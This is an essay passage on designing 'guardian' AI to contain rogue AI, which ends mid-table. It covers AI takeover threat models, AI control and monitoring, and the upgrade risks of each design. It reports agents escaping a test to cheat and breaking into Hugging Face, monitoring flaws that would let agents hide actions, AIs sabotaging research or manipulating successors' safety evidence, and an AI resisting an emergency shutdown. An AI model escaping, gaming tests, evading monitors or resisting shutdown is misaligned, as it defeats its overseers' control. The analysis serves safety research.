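The model assumes that a rogue will improve itself if it can, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more ability. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that this overlooks the risk to the AI system itself. People fear more capable AI because it may pursue different goals and be strong enough to get its way, and he argues that an AI system faces the same danger if it builds a more capable successor. He uses words like "fear" as a metaphor, claiming only that the system would act as if it were afraid.

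The system may have trouble giving its successor the same goals, because training can produce goals that differ from the ones the developers rewarded. Salib describes an AI whose developers rewarded it for opening chests with keys. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, it went on collecting all the keys, although half were useless. An AI system may likewise have goals that nobody wrote down, spread across billions of parameters that it cannot interpret any better than its developers can. It could not simply copy those goals into a successor that it had trained differently.

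Whether the system improves itself then depends on the order in which it learns to recognise this risk, improve AI and align a successor with its own goals. Salib expects it to acquire these abilities in order of difficulty. Most people can understand the risk, only a few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI able to improve itself would therefore already know the danger, and would wait until it had solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

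If he is right, a rogue's doubling time could be very long, and a static guardian might have years to find it. But a rogue can also grow by running more copies of itself, which does not change its goals. Salib replies that this too is risky, because a system whose goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself would see a copy with the same kind of goal as a competitor. He considers faster hardware less risky for the system, but thinks people would be more likely to notice the work involved, such as building a chip factory. A rogue that took over existing chips would not need to build a factory.

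Being hunted would also weaken the rogue's reasons for caution. Suppose it has a 10% chance of achieving its goals if it stays as it is, because the guardian will probably find it, while a successor would certainly escape but has only a 30% chance of sharing those goals. The rogue then does better by building the successor. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, by Otto Barten and Sammy Martin, similarly argues that an AI system that expects people to shut it down has reason to attempt a takeover even if it will probably fail. The guardian can therefore rely less on the restraint that Salib describes as it gets closer to finding the rogue.

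People can improve an AI system even if it has no reason to improve itself, and Salib accepts that developers might push AI to superhuman levels directly. In Herd's scenario, the owner tells the AI to hide and grow, and an AI that follows orders would do so. Salib also suggests that AI systems might sabotage human research to prevent stronger AI from appearing. A rogue AI with that aim would have a reason to interfere with the guardian's upgrades, and this interference would do the most damage to a guardian that depended on them.

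### How long detection took in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test of their hacking skills and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. The incident shows how long people took to notice the breakout, but not how fast a rogue AI might grow, because the agents were not trying to build better versions of themselves.

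| Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July: the break-in at Hugging Face begins | 16 July: Hugging Face announces that it has found an intruder | 5 days |
| 11 July: the break-in at Hugging Face begins | 19 July: a security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation | 8 days |
| 26 May: an agent gains internet access that OpenAI did not intend | 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in | 55 days |

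Hugging Face was quicker than the table suggests. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates the detection to "earlier this week", and 16 July was a Thursday, so Hugging Face probably took two to four days. OpenAI took longer to discover its own part. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

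In the pursuit example, a static guardian has three months before the rogue becomes dangerous, so eight days would be fast enough and 55 days would leave about five weeks to respond. If the rogue doubled every week instead of every month, it would grow more than 200-fold in 55 days and pass the guardian.

One OpenAI team noticed as early as late May that an agent was exchanging messages and reaching the internet when it should not have been. The people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. A guardian that could see both teams' reports might have stopped the agents before July without being more capable than the people involved. This favours the head-start view, because the delay came from poor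 communication, which a static guardian could fix.

The incident was also easier to detect than an escape by a rogue AI on hidden hardware would be. The agents ran in OpenAI's own evaluations and left messages and records of their reasoning that investigators could read afterwards. A rogue that concealed itself would leave less evidence, and finding it might take abilities close to its own. OpenAI has since put more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning, but this works only for models it can observe. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If open models remain six to seven months behind in cyber skills, they would reach that level in early 2027, and their users could run them without this monitoring.

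The agents also became more dangerous without any of them becoming more capable, because they shared discoveries, divided up the work and combined the computing power of separate test runs. In the pursuit model, this amounts to a sudden increase in f. A guardian that estimated the danger from a single agent's ability would have set its deadline too late. But the agents coordinated badly, and some ignored others' requests and got in their way.

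### Responding to a rogue

On 5 July, OpenAI's security team began to remove the agents' unauthorised access, and the company later rebuilt the affected system and restarted its tests. But by 8 July, the agents had regained internet access and a way to exchange messages. OpenAI ended the episode only after the alert on 19 July, when it began stopping the test runs. It later locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs.

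Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response to a rogue AI into containment, which takes away the system's freedom to operate, and neutralisation, which removes the threat. Restoring normal service after containment alone recreates the conditions in which the system escaped. A hostile system might leave dormant copies on many devices or persuade somebody to let it out again. In the pursuit model, if containment destroyed 99% of a rogue's computing power and the rogue then doubled its remaining computing power every month, it would be back where it started in under seven months.

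An incident like OpenAI's might therefore never end if the AI copied itself. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* cites research in which large models showed the potential to replicate themselves, including by taking their own weights and setting up cloud computers to run on. Showing that potential in an experiment does not prove that a system could survive for months while people searched for it. But if one did, a guardian would be needed at least until somebody found the last copy.

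Gruetzemacher's containment plan targets the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electrical power that an advanced AI system needs to operate, rather than relying on outsmarting the rogue. He sets out measures for three levels of severity. For a hostile AI, the mildest level includes monitoring it more closely, isolating particular systems and using other AI systems against it. The middle level includes shutting down networks and denying it computing power. At the most severe level, governments would cut power and production and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

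For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock markets. They can act without waiting for a person to decide. A hostile AI would adapt to measures it could predict, so he wants people to authorise each step against it and check the results, which takes longer. He leaves detection out of his framework but argues that the response should still work when detection is poor.

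Measures like these favour the head-start view because people can prepare them in advance. Gruetzemacher wants cryptographic locks and physical switches that only people control, since even a superintelligent system could not get around certain physical and mathematical limits. He expects such measures to make recovery possible, though very expensive, in some situations where it would otherwise be impossible. But the framework is untested, and the severe measures would also disrupt the guardian, which needs data centres, networks and power. It would need its own protected supply of these to keep working.

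Leaders may also hesitate to switch off systems that people's lives depend on. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends stockpiling food and medicine and keeping spare power capacity, so that leaders know the harm from a shutdown will be manageable. In the pursuit model, these reserves shorten the response time without making the guardian more capable.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic about what good AI systems could do in practice. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He thinks that in many scenarios powerful good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones because attack is easier than defence, people do not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, or the defenders lack the resources. He also thinks better cybersecurity, international coordination and a more resilient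 society are unlikely to solve these problems.

The measures he thinks might work are extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, rely on friendly AGIs that do not let people correct them, or build a vast defence system after an AI catastrophe. He considers all of these unlikely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AI so aggressively, and partly because imperfect execution could be disastrous. His objection about trust does not depend on capability. If the guardian finds a rogue AI in a day but its operators take three months to let it act, a faster-growing guardian would not help much unless it could act without their permission.

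Legal limits could delay the guardian as well. Barten and Martin compare several legal forms for a defensive AI. As a private security company, it might have few powers outside its clients' systems. As a police force, it could act only after the rogue had broken a law, and only within one country. An army or a secret service could act abroad, but other countries might treat this as an attack. But a lawful guardian can use money, staff and official cooperation that the rogue may not have.

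Hugging Face ran into another kind of restriction when it tried to analyse the attack. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company first asked leading commercial models for help, but their safety rules blocked the work. It then turned to GLM, a family of open models. The attacking agents had been running with reduced safeguards because OpenAI was testing the limits of their abilities, so they had fewer restrictions than the models Hugging Face tried first. A guardian would need permission in advance to study attacks, and safeguards against misuse of that permission.

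### When a stronger guardian can still lose

The harm threshold depends on which kinds of attack are possible. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre explains why it matters how hard a decisive weapon is to make. Nuclear weapons strongly favour attack, but making them takes scarce uranium and a complicated industry, so only about nine countries have them. If anyone could make one from household materials, a ban would have little hope of working.

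How much a guardian gains from its size depends on how well extra resources can make up for lower intelligence. Tyre gives the example of two AI systems that fight each other with fleets of drones, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent one needs to compensate. If it needs a few, a guardian with far more hardware can beat a more intelligent rogue. If it needs a million, even a small advantage in intelligence could be decisive, and the guardian would have to remain at least as intelligent as every rogue.

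New technology also keeps changing the balance between attack and defence. Even if defence has the advantage when advanced AI arrives, Tyre expects that advantage to last a few months at most. A guardian that prepared for today's weapons and then stopped improving would be unprepared for the next ones, unless it prevented people and rogue AIs from inventing them.

One reader objected that few weapons have given attackers such a large advantage. Russia could choose how to attack Ukraine and still could not defeat it, and German submarines did great damage to Allied shipping but did not win the First World War. Tyre replied that aggressors usually want to conquer a country, not destroy it, and that people may remember mostly the evenly matched wars because one-sided ones end quickly or never start. He was unsure how much weight to give the objection. It at least suggests that a rogue might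 need broad superiority to take over, which would give the guardian more time than the one-eighth threshold allows.

If no cheap and decisive weapon exists, Tyre thinks a hostile AI might still win by accumulating wealth over months or years, though this would be slower and probably easier to notice. A reader suggested that a guardian might not have to act before any hostile AI exists. It could wait until it knew a system was hostile, provided the system still lacked the resources to do much harm. The pursuit model measures how long this interval lasts, and Tyre's conditions determine whether it is long enough to be useful.

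Another approach is to raise the harm threshold. In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a reply to a forecast of very fast AI progress, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants defence to focus more on protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") and less on hunting attackers. He worries that a powerful AI could take over a centralised defence system and use it to attack. In the pursuit example, if better-protected software and stronger defences against disease raised the threshold from one-eighth to one-half, a static guardian would have five months instead of three. One commenter doubted that societies would invest so much in advance, since even Covid-19 did not lead them to stop risky laboratory research on viruses.

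Protective measures have to cover every kind of attack that could be decisive. Barten and Martin write that several imperfect layers of defence may be enough together, but not if winning in a single area is sufficient for a takeover. For example, if a rogue AI could threaten everyone with one weapon of mass destruction, well-protected software would not prevent a takeover.

### Copying the rogue's strategy

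Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) describes a condition under which the side with more resources could keep its advantage. The condition is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one. The assumption comes from an argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people divide into 99 groups that are each as effective as the AI, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, and people should keep 99% of the total influence.

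In the pursuit model, this assumption means that the guardian can copy the rogue's way of growing, so both double at the same rate and the rogue never catches up. A guardian with most of the world's computing power would not need better ideas than the rogue, as long as it could learn and use the rogue's methods. It could not do this if it had stopped improving, so the assumption supports the maintained-lead view more directly than the head-start view.

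Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers alignment the most important. If people can build very capable AI but cannot make it pursue their goals, a strategy that relies on such AI works only for the rogue. A guardian would have to solve this problem for each new version of itself, while a rogue that did not care what its successors wanted could skip it.

Other exceptions come from what people need. People have to stay alive, so an AI that does not depend on them can threaten to release a plague. Machines have weaknesses too, because they rely on complex infrastructure, which Gruetzemacher's containment measures target. If an AI does whatever a person wants, a rogue AI may also be able to change that person's mind instead of defeating the AI. People could avoid this by cutting themselves off from one another, but Christiano thinks they may not be willing to.

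Some strategies help only the smaller side. If 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% cannot make an equivalent threat. A rogue AI may also take risks that people would refuse, or put all its resources into gaining influence while people spend most of theirs on living well. Christiano estimates that if people spent only a tenth of their resources on the long-term future, an AI with 1% of the world's resources could end up with about 10% of the influence.

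Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to use while looking for the places where it fails. He was mainly concerned with who shapes the long-term future, and 99% of the influence is a good result by that standard. A guardian has a harder task, because the remaining 1% may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Christiano adds that a large majority can stop a minority from doing something bad without copying its strategy. To do that, the majority has to know that the minority exists and what it is planning.

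Wei Dai argued in comments on the post that people may be unable to copy a subtle strategy because they don't understand it. He concluded that an AI that defers to its users' short-term wishes would do worse than one that pursued their real interests with all its ability, especially if hostile AI systems were exploiting the users' mistakes. Christiano replied that a deferential AI could still gather resources well, because its users want to stay in control and would want resources to use later. If Dai is right, a guardian that has to explain every step to its operators could fall behind a rogue that has far fewer resources.

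## How much the guardian itself should grow

A guardian that keeps improving is harder for a rogue AI to overtake. But each improvement may also damage the goals that led people to trust it. Its designers could freeze it at a set level, let it grow only when it detects a rival, have it keep pace with rivals, or let it grow without limit.

| Design | What it has to achieve | How it is most likely to fail |
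|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Keep every rival below its own fixed level | A rival slips past it, or the world changes until its instructions no longer fit |
| Grows on detection | Notice a rival with its present abilities, then grow in time | It notices too late, or grows in response to false alarms |
| Keeps pace | Match the best rival's rate of improvement for as long as rivals improve | One of many upgrades corrupts its goals, or a hidden rival is faster than it thinks |
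| Grows without limit | Have the right goals before it starts and keep them throughout | Its goals are wrong and nobody can stop it |

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) described a frozen guardian that would postpone the Singularity until people knew how to bring it about safely. The Singularity is the point at which AI far more intelligent than people changes the world in ways no one can predict. His AI Nanny would be "mildly superhuman", perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a large force of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation.

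The guardian's goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its work, helping to end disease and scarcity, and avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand. It would listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misreading its instructions. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or rapidly changing its general intelligence. Within 200 years, it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

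The word "rapidly" matters over such a long term. If the Nanny's capability grew by 1% a year, it would be about seven times as capable after 200 years, and at 5% a year, about 17,000 times. Goertzel also writes that the Nanny could not make itself dramatically more intelligent, so he seems to want something close to a freeze. To get one, the designers would have to limit the Nanny's total growth as well as its growth rate.

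The length of the term is not very definite either. Goertzel calls the 200-year figure "somewhat arbitrary". The phrase "within 200 years" would allow an early handover, but when he imagines people solving the problem after 20 years, he assumes they would have to wait the other 180. If they still had no solution after 200 years, they could relaunch the Nanny for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for giving up control. The abstract of his later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity "eternally".

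Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technology, that people need less and less money and skill to do great damage with it, and that they will become less and less able to monitor it. He thinks an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely become vastly more intelligent, because keeping an AI's goals intact through radical self-improvement is very difficult. He gives the Nanny a limited term because he thinks permanent limits on technology would be undesirable.

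Goertzel considers the objection that the Nanny might not recognise a new technology smarter than itself. He answers by comparing the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The comparison works if the people it supervises have only their own brains, but AI researchers now work with AI systems. The Nanny would have to keep those systems well below its own level, and it may be hard to say which ones to forbid. Sotala and Yampolskiy note in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015) that Goertzel himself, in a paper with Joel Pitt, thought there was no clear line between narrow AI and AGI and that attempts to draw one had failed.

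Another objection comes from Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any AI system will tend to seek power and resources. Goertzel thinks this applies to systems competing with others of similar strength. The Nanny would have no such competitors unless somebody got past its defences. But a guardian has to be safe in that case, because people will need it most then.

The Nanny would also need a head start. One reader thought that several human-level AIs would probably appear at about the same time, some of them warlike, and that the Nanny might not be the strongest. Goertzel accepts that somebody would have to impose the Nanny on the world, or that the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. He answers only "Oops" to the objection that people might discover a fatal flaw just after the launch, and he offers no remedy.

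### The replies on LessWrong

Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, posted extracts from the proposal on the online forum LessWrong. A commenter, jimrandomh, thought a time-limited ban on self-modification and self-improvement was probably a good safeguard, but only for a short period, as a step in developing and testing an AI. The commenter did not think it would make a capped AI safe to put in charge of the world. An AI's goals can drift even without self-modification, because the world changes and so do the definitions the AI uses to interpret it. For example, an instruction to protect human beings might come to mean something different once people could copy their minds onto computers.

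The rule against doing what most people would oppose also has gaps. People cannot object to a plan they do not understand, and the Nanny could divide an objectionable plan into harmless-looking pieces. People might also come to trust it so much that they stopped objecting to anything. The Nanny's openness to correction is a weakness too, because somebody could persuade it into a worse reading of its goals. jimrandomh suggested that it listen only to a few exceptionally good thinkers, but they would have to stay sane and keep their values into extreme old age.

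Other commenters denied that a Nanny would be easier to build than a fully trustworthy superintelligence. MinibearRex argued that anyone who could reliably program goals into an AI smarter than people must already have solved the problem of stating human values. Vladimir Nesov thought the Nanny might even be harder to build, since it faces the usual difficulties and also has a specific task. TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg report in *Nanny AI* that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon similarly thought a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems.

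These objections seem right about choosing the goals, but a freeze still has some advantage, because a growing guardian must not only start with good goals but also keep them through every redesign. However, MinibearRex pointed out that an AI smarter than a human could presumably write another AI smarter than itself, so a freeze must also stop the guardian from building a successor.

The handover is difficult for the same reason. A better AI would be a threatening technology, as jimrandomh pointed out, and preparing it would take the kind of research that the Nanny exists to prevent. Carl Shulman suggested that the ban should probably cover only unauthorised or unsupervised work. The Nanny would then have to let one research project approach its own level while stopping all the others, and a mistake about that project could be fatal. The handover would also be a single enormous upgrade, so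 a freeze postpones the risk of growth without removing it, though it would give people up to 200 years to prepare.

The handover might also never happen. Richard Kennaway compared the Nanny's term to the British income tax, which Robert Peel introduced as a temporary measure in 1842. The tax expires every year, and Parliament renews it.

### What thirty upgrades cost

Suppose a guardian doubles its capability every four months for ten years. It goes through 30 upgrades and ends up about a billion times as capable as it was. If each upgrade has a 1% chance of corrupting its goals, the chance that its goals survive all 30 is 0.99^30, or about 74%.

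A single upgrade with a 26% chance of corrupting the goals carries the same total risk as ten years of the small upgrades. With the single upgrade, the chance that the goals survive drops to 74% on the first day and stays there. With the small upgrades, it is still 86% after five years, but it falls to 40% after 30 years if they continue. Over the Nanny's full 200 years, the same schedule would mean 600 upgrades and a 0.2% chance that the goals survived.

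Small steps are better if people can check the guardian between them. If tests catch nine out of ten corrupted versions before they go into service, the risk per upgrade falls to 0.1%, and the chance of getting through all 30 upgrades without corruption rises to 97%. A single billionfold jump leaves no intermediate versions to test, and the testers' best tools are a billion times weaker than the new system.

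Whether even smaller steps would help depends on how the risk of each upgrade changes with its size. If every retraining carries a 1% risk, whatever its size, the goals have only a 55% chance of surviving 60 half-sized upgrades. If the risk instead falls with the square of the step's size, each half-sized upgrade carries a 0.25% risk, and the chance is 86%. Nobody has measured either relationship.

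Three upgrades a year, each with a 1% risk of corrupting the guardian, add about three percentage points of risk a year. If a frozen guardian has less than about a 3% chance a year of failing to contain its rivals, growing at this pace raises the total risk, even if the larger guardian never loses to a rival. A corrupted guardian may also be worse than a failure of containment, since it already controls the surveillance and the robots.

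### Whether the risks are independent

The 74% figure assumes that the risk in each upgrade is independent. In practice, the guardian's developers would probably use much the same method each time, so the method's flaws would recur. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the method is entirely safe and a 10% chance that it corrupts the guardian's goals in one upgrade out of ten. The first upgrade still carries a 1% risk, but the goals have about a 90% chance of surviving all 30, because most of the risk lies in whether the method is safe, and that doesn't change between upgrades.

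If tests always revealed corruption, a string of clean upgrades would be reassuring. Thirty of them would reduce the chance that the method was bad from 10% to about 0.5%.

But the tests may be unreliable for the same reason that the guardian is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that misaligned AI systems used widely inside AI companies might be able to manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence about their safety. If a corrupted guardian could always fake its results, its operators would learn nothing about the method from 30 apparently clean upgrades, and the chance that they were already relying on a corrupted system would be nearly 10%. One bad upgrade could also corrupt all the later ones, because each version would help build and test the next.

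The risk from each upgrade may also rise as the guardian moves further from anything people understand. If the first upgrade carries a 1% risk and each later one is 1.1 times as risky as the one before, the 30th carries a risk of about 16%, and the guardian's goals have only an 18% chance of surviving all 30. If Salib is right that AI systems will avoid building successors whose goals they cannot verify, a sound guardian would refuse a doubtful upgrade. That might help, though a rival might then overtake it.

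### Growing on demand and keeping pace

The other designs differ mainly in how many upgrades they need. The table assumes a 1% risk for each one and invented growth rates.

| Design | Upgrades in ten years | Chance that the goals survive the upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0 | 100% |
| Grows on detection: two rivals, three doublings each | 6 | 94% |
| Keeps pace with rivals that double every five years | 2 | 98% |
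| Keeps pace with rivals that double every year | 10 | 90% |
| Keeps pace with rivals that double every four months | 30 | 74% |
| Doubles every month without limit | 120 | 30% |

A guardian that keeps pace may need fewer upgrades than one that grows only when it detects a threat, if it first slows its rivals. Controls on chips and research therefore make the guardian safer by reducing how much it has to grow. In the table, a guardian that relied on staying ahead without slowing its rivals would take 15 times as many risks as one that held them to a doubling every five years.

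A guardian that waits to grow until it detects a rogue may grow too late. In the pursuit example with a detection limit, the guardian notices a rogue that has 1/32 of the guardian's capability, two months before the rogue becomes dangerous. If each doubling takes the guardian four months, it cannot finish even one in that time. To upgrade it in time, its developers would have to prepare and test the upgrade in advance and keep it locked away.

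Suppose a version of the guardian eight times as capable were ready to install. If the danger depends on the rogue's capability relative to the guardian's, the guardian has five months instead of two. But if the rogue becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, the guardian gains no time. The stored version would also be the most valuable thing a thief could steal.

This design also creates a conflict of interest, because a guardian whose goals are easier to achieve with more capability gains from reporting a rival, whether or not one exists. An enemy could also stage false alarms to rush the guardian into risky upgrades. If haste raised the risk of each upgrade altering the guardian's goals from 1% to 3%, the chance of those goals surviving six upgrades would fall from 94% to 83%. The operators could reduce both problems by using a separate system that gains nothing from the upgrades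 to detect rivals, and by letting people decide whether to install each upgrade.

To keep pace, the guardian has to know how fast its rivals are improving. It can measure public models fairly well, but not a hidden project, so it would need a margin. If it plans for rivals that double every four months when they actually double once a year, it runs 20 unnecessary upgrades in ten years, which lowers the chance that its goals survive by about 16 percentage points. If it plans for yearly doubling and a hidden rival doubles every four months, the rival gains two doublings a year and closes an eightfold gap in 18 months.

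### The Sysop

Ten years before the AI Nanny, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described nearly the opposite design. Yudkowsky hoped the first AI to pass human ability would be a "Transition Guide", a system with good goals and more power to influence the world than any group of people has. He saw no good reason why it should not "race at maximum speed to superintelligence" and acquire all the material power it could.

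He argued that people fear power because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, and that an AI would not have this tendency unless somebody put it there. He added that his verdict held only if humans alone are corruptible in this way, and that the AI would need to be able to make the decision itself.

Yudkowsky thought the Transition Guide would probably create a "Sysop", a single underlying operating system for the whole Solar System. People could live as they liked, and the Sysop would step in only to stop acts such as turning one's own property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house.

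His argument for a single system applies whether attack or defence is easier. Suppose instead that each new superintelligence ran its own society. If attack is easier, one of them will eventually take over every society that cannot defend itself. If defence is easier, the societies are safe from one another, but nobody can rescue the victims when one of them creates and tortures vast numbers of conscious beings. The argument for the first case is like Arbital's about the deck of cards. The second case gives the guardian a much larger job than preventing catastrophe, and that job requires power over every society.

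The one advantage of unlimited growth over keeping pace is that, if capability has a ceiling, the guardian reaches it sooner and can stop upgrading. If the ceiling is about 1,000 times its starting level, the guardian needs ten doublings. If each has a 1% risk of changing its goals, they have about a 90% chance of surviving all ten. A guardian that doubled every month would finish within a year, while one that kept pace with slower rivals might take the same risks over decades. The advantage disappears if there is no ceiling or if it is very high.

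The Sysop design fails badly if its initial goals are slightly wrong. A frozen guardian with the same error may do limited harm, and people might still find a way to replace it, but a Sysop would control everything they could use to correct it.

### Checking and replacing the guardian

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to monitor the AI's growth in its early stages. He proposed a "controlled ascent", in which a program counts the improvements the AI has made to itself since its programmers last checked on it. In his example, the AI's own goals lead it to stop improving itself and call the programmers after 50,000 unchecked changes, and to save its state and shut down at 51,000. If it reaches 51,050, a separate program shuts it down whether or not it cooperates.

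He thought the emergency program would work only on a fairly young AI. A more capable one would notice that it had been switched off for eight hours and might see the interruption as a fault to repair. Beyond that point, the safeguards work only if the AI agrees with them. It might agree if it believes that its goals could contain errors and that too much growth without outside guidance could make those errors worse. People therefore cannot keep control of a growing guardian just by installing an emergency program in the first version.

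This also applies to the Nanny, despite the freeze. If the Nanny can supervise people as a person supervises chimps, people can supervise the Nanny only about as well as chimps could supervise a person. But the freeze stops the gap from widening, and people could study the same system for decades. With a guardian that doubles every four months, the gap would grow eightfold every year.

Checking also takes time. Suppose people need three weeks to examine each new version. If the guardian doubles its capability every four months, that is about a sixth of each doubling period, but if it doubles every month, it is more than two-thirds. If the guardian waits for each check while a rival skips the checks, it loses three weeks per upgrade, and a four-month lead is gone after six upgrades. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that the shorter a project's lead, the faster its controlled ascent must be, so that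 checks take little time compared with the differences in speed between projects.

If the guardian grows in steps, operators who come to distrust the newest version can return to the previous one, which they have known for longer and which is half as capable. After several upgrades, however, the last version they fully trust may be too weak to hold back current rivals. If capability doubles every four months, a two-year-old version is 1/64 as capable as the newest.

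Another possibility is to replace the single guardian with a network of AGIs. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe Goertzel and Pitt's idea for a network that would monitor the world and stop any member from suddenly gaining too much power. Members could be replaced one at a time, and others of similar ability could check each one. But if they were all trained the same way, they might share a flaw, and the whole network could then fail for the same reason as a single guardian.

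### Leaders who had to choose in 2026

In 2026, two leading AI companies faced a choice between checking their systems and keeping up with competitors. Deciding whether to pause a guardian would be a similar choice, though nobody has had to make it.

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the pause to 2 September, while earlier press reports put it on 20 September. Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most about four weeks. If capability doubles every four months, a competitor that kept training would have gained at most about 18% on OpenAI, a small loss for a company in the lead.

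OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its defences. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it barred its frontier models from the internet during training and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming training.

The check was still incomplete. On 22 October, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. If a guardian's monitoring had the same kind of weakness, its operators could approve an upgrade based on a record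 missing its most important parts.

OpenAI also gave up a release. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still cited the model as one the company had held back. It also says that OpenAI's new requirements, such as a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, slow its releases. Holding back a release costs a company revenue, but the company can still learn from the model. A guardian's operators would lose more by holding back an upgrade, because it protects no one until they install it.

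In 2023, Anthropic committed in advance to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It replaced this promise on 24 February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The Edge Singapore reported that the company would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* adds that Anthropic would still consider a delay if it had such a lead, or if there was strong evidence that all developers of highly capable AI were taking robust precautions. If competitors were moving ahead with weaker protections, it "will not necessarily delay".

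Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

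*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an EA Forum post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for making the promise seem firmer. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders believe the company broke its commitments and that some now think no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

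The policy has changed four times since then, but the reasoning has stayed the same. Anthropic described its 2 April changes as minor clarifications. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic still explains the new approach as a response to a collective action problem, although it writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It also keeps commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations.

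The new condition makes safety depend on having a lead. If a "significant lead" meant six months, no developer's publicly visible lead since GPT-4's would have been long enough. Under the same rule, a guardian's operators could pause to check it only while it was comfortably ahead. In a close race, they would have to keep upgrading it when they had the least time to test each upgrade. If the guardian had already slowed its rivals, its operators would have more time to pause, so it would be better to slow them before the upgrades became dangerous.

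## How rival states and developers react to each plan

In the examples so far, rivals improved at a fixed rate whatever the guardian did. Real governments and companies would learn of or suspect a plan to build a guardian, and would change what they do. Some of their reactions could end the plan before the guardian faced a rogue AI.

### What a rival gains by resisting

Suppose one state is about to build a guardian, and a rival has to decide whether to accept the plan. The scores below are invented and measure how much each state values an outcome. Both states value today's balance of power at 6.

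Under the head-start plan, the leader sets up its prevention once. If the rival does nothing, the leader's payoff is 9 and the rival's is 2, because the rival must live under rules it cannot change. The rival can instead attack before the leader finishes. An attack reduces the rival's payoff by 1.5 and the leader's by 3, and has an even chance of restoring today's balance, which gives the rival 6. The rival's expected payoff from attacking is therefore 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 − 1.5 = 2.5, slightly more than from doing nothing.

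Under the maintained-lead plan, the rival stays independent but always weaker, an outcome worth 4 to it and 8 to the leader. The rival can also spend 0.5 on spying, sabotage and its own research, which gives it a 5% chance each year of closing the gap, or about 40% over ten years. Closing the gap is worth 6 to the rival, so the effort is worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 − 0.5 = 4.3, slightly more than the 4 it gets by accepting the lead. The leader has to spend 1 on protecting itself, and its expected payoff falls from 8 to 6.2.

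| Leader's plan | Rival accepts it | Rival resists |
|---|---|---|
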